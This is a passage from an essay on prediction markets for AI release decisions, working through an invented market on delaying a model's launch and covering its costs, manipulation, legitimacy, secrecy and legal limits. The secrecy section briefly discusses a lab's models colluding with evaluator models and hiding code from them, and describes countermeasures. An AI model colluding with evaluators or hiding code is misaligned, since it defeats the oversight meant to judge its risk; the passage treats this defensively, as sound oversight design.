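AI systems can also trade. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi, and that a developer at another company had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Both traded on ordinary markets, which offer far more profit than a market on an obscure AI rule would.

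*Prediction Markets and AI Diffusion*, a 2024 essay, suggests having a language model read everything a person has written about AI and place hundreds of tiny bets on their behalf, so that thousands of questions would have active markets. Someone had asked its author to bet on whether SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would lower Meta's share price if it passed. The author thought the bill would be harmful, but for reasons that had little to do with Meta's shares. Hundreds of small bets might represent such a view better than one large bet.

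Abaluck suggests that laboratories run internal markets and give employees money that they must use for trading. Evaluators could then take the prices into account. Google set a precedent with an internal market called Prophit, in which about 20% of employees placed bets over three years, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. The forum user skybrian quotes a passage from the article that attributes Prophit's success partly to internal openness, since everyone at Google could see the figures on which the bets depended, such as the number of Gmail users. The passage also says that a vice-president at Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, thought forecasts of safety measures there would help departments communicate.

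AI laboratories keep many safety results from most of their own staff, so they might have to choose between keeping a market secret and having well-informed traders. Someone would also have to design the conditions for a market on a release decision.

### A market on delaying a release

Suppose a laboratory has finished a model and has to choose between releasing it on 1 March and testing it for another three months. FutureSearch's requirements more or less hold, since one board decides, soon, and can't undo a release once people have used the model. The design below is invented, and uses the numbers from the earlier release example. If further testing would find and fix a serious fault three times out of four, the risk of an incident with a delay is

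0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × (0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 30%) = 3.4%,

compared with 7.6% for an immediate release.

Bets are conditional on which of two published options the laboratory chooses. The options are general release on 1 March, or no wider access before 1 June, with a list of the tests the laboratory will run. This avoids the vagueness of Kalshi's contract on pauses, which a brief halt could satisfy. The safety team must use its veto before trading starts, because a later veto would mean that private test results determined which bets were cancelled.

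Each contract pays $1 if the model is involved in an incident that kills someone or does more than $100 million of damage within 12 months of the release date in its option. A common end date would make delay look safer by giving the later release three fewer months in which an incident could occur. An investigator named in advance decides from records whether the model was involved, which is easier than deciding whether it was the cause. Harms that take more than 12 months to appear don't count, which is a weakness of any outcome that settles this soon.

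The traders would be sixty registered outsiders and several automated forecasters. They would read the same test results as the board, in a secure system, and sharing these results would remove the main source of selection bias. The laboratory, its staff, its investors and its competitors could not trade, because they have a stake in the answer. Testers would answer the traders' questions instead of trading.

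All scheduled tests end before trading opens, so no expected news can arrive after the prices are set and before the board decides. Trading lasts five days. Only the average prices from one randomly chosen hour of the last day count, which makes it harder to time a last-minute attempt to move them. The board acts that evening.

An automated market maker opens both markets at a public estimate of 8%, with the liquidity parameter b set to $10,000. Moving the prices to 7.6 and 3.4 cents would earn the traders an average of only about $180 in total, which is too little for a week's work. The sponsor therefore gives each of the 60 traders a $3,000 account, and they keep whatever is left in their accounts when the market settles. They must submit a reasoned forecast before trading, since they could otherwise collect $3,000 for doing nothing.

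The accounts cost $180,000. Hanson's post *Futarchy Details* suggests subsidies of roughly a third of the value that proposals add on average, so that amount would be reasonable if the market's advice were worth at least $540,000 per release.

Suppose that a delay costs the laboratory $20 million and an incident costs society $1 billion on average. A delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an incident by more than 2 percentage points, so the board favours a delay if the release price is more than 2 cents above the delay price. Here the gap is 4.2 cents, so the board favours a delay. A public draw then selects the favoured option with 95% probability and the other with 5%. The exchange divides payoffs by the probability of the option drawn, which gives traders a reason to price both options accurately.

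The lottery is expensive. The sponsor needs about $505,000 in reserve, in case the less likely option comes up and an incident follows. When a delay is the better choice, a 5% chance of releasing anyway costs

0.05 × ($42 million − $20 million) = $1.1 million

on average, which is far more than the accounts, and the board might still refuse to obey the draw.

Limited accounts stop a laboratory with $20 million at stake from spending enough to set the price, but they also make a low price easier to raise than to lower. A bet against a rare event risks a lot to win a little, so one trader can push a price of 8 cents up to 9.4 cents but down only to 7.9. A competitor who bribed two or three traders could therefore cause a delay unless many others spent their accounts betting against those traders.

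Ordinary pricing errors matter more. If each price is typically off by 3 cents and the errors are independent, the gap will fall below 2 cents about 30% of the time, leading the board to wrongly favour release. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, this falls to about 12%. The sponsor should also compare the final prices with the forecasts that traders submitted beforehand. In the replication trial described earlier, a survey did almost as well as the market. If a laboratory found the same, it could drop the trading and the lottery.

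### Legitimacy

The first objection to such a market is that it lets 60 unelected people decide what risk the public should bear. Hanson would answer that these people only forecast, while elected officials, or a regulator answerable to them, decide how much an incident matters. The Tony Blair Institute goes further and hopes markets could restore trust in government by producing better results.

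However, the result can depend on the cost officials assign to an incident. If they put it at $400 million instead of $1 billion, the threshold rises from 2 points to 5, and the same prices favour an immediate release. A laboratory that couldn't trade could still lobby over that figure. The regulator would at least have to publish its estimate, which a board that decides in private never has to do. A market could also begin as advice, with the board publishing its reasons whenever it went against the prices.

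### Secrecy

Traders and evaluators need to see material that competitors and attackers would want. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* acknowledges that markets could leak dangerous information, and that people may behave worse if they expect a leak. They might stop writing down bad test results, for example.

Abaluck would run the evaluators in secure environments with no outgoing network connection. They would release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. He would punish deliberate concealment with fines, loss of the right to train or deploy frontier models, and, in some cases, criminal charges. To make it harder for a laboratory's models to collude with the evaluators, he would use evaluators from several developers and not tell the laboratories which ones.

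Abaluck doubts that anyone could entirely prevent a model from hiding code, and wants evaluators to allow for this in their forecasts. A laboratory with suspicious gaps in its records would then get a higher risk estimate, which would give it a reason to keep good records. For the most sensitive models, which require secrecy, his evaluators have an advantage over a market because a computer program is easier to seal off than sixty human traders.

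### Legal limits on event contracts

Many countries have long treated prediction markets as illegal gambling. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission approved Kalshi as an exchange in November 2020. By mid-2026, the industry had gone from "semi-illegal" to being worth billions (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). But *Prediction Markets and AI Diffusion* warns that the commission could still outlaw new kinds of market with little public resistance. Since 2010, American law has also let it ban contracts involving terrorism, war or crime if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A contract on an AI-assisted biological attack would be an obvious candidate for such a ban.

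A sponsor can avoid some of this by not taking bets. In the release design, traders risk only money the sponsor gives them, which looks more like a consultant's bonus than a wager, though a lawyer would have to confirm that in each country. Abaluck's evaluators don't bet at all. *well capitalized prediction markets for measuring ais economic impacts* requests $250,000 to plan a pilot of large markets on AI and the economy, including money for working out the legal requirements, so even supporters of simpler, unconditional markets regard the legal question as open.

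### Incentives to cause harm

A trader who has bet on a disaster gains if it happens, and so has an incentive to cause it. The Tony Blair Institute gives the milder example of someone who bets that test scores won't improve and then bribes a teacher to teach badly. It concludes that some questions may be unsuitable for markets if this risk is too high.

Limiting the stakes is the best protection against traders causing incidents for profit. In the release design, a trader who bet her whole account on an incident after an immediate release would usually gain about $1,700 if one happened, or $32,000 if immediate release had been the unlikely option in the draw. The sponsor would know her name, and an investigator would already be looking into the incident. Anyone able and willing to cause $100 million of damage could make more, with less risk of being noticed, by betting against the laboratory's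 business partners on the stock market. This argument does not hold for an anonymous exchange that allows unlimited bets on mass deaths. For disasters of that size, a regulator would be safer using forecasters whose pay does not depend on what happens.
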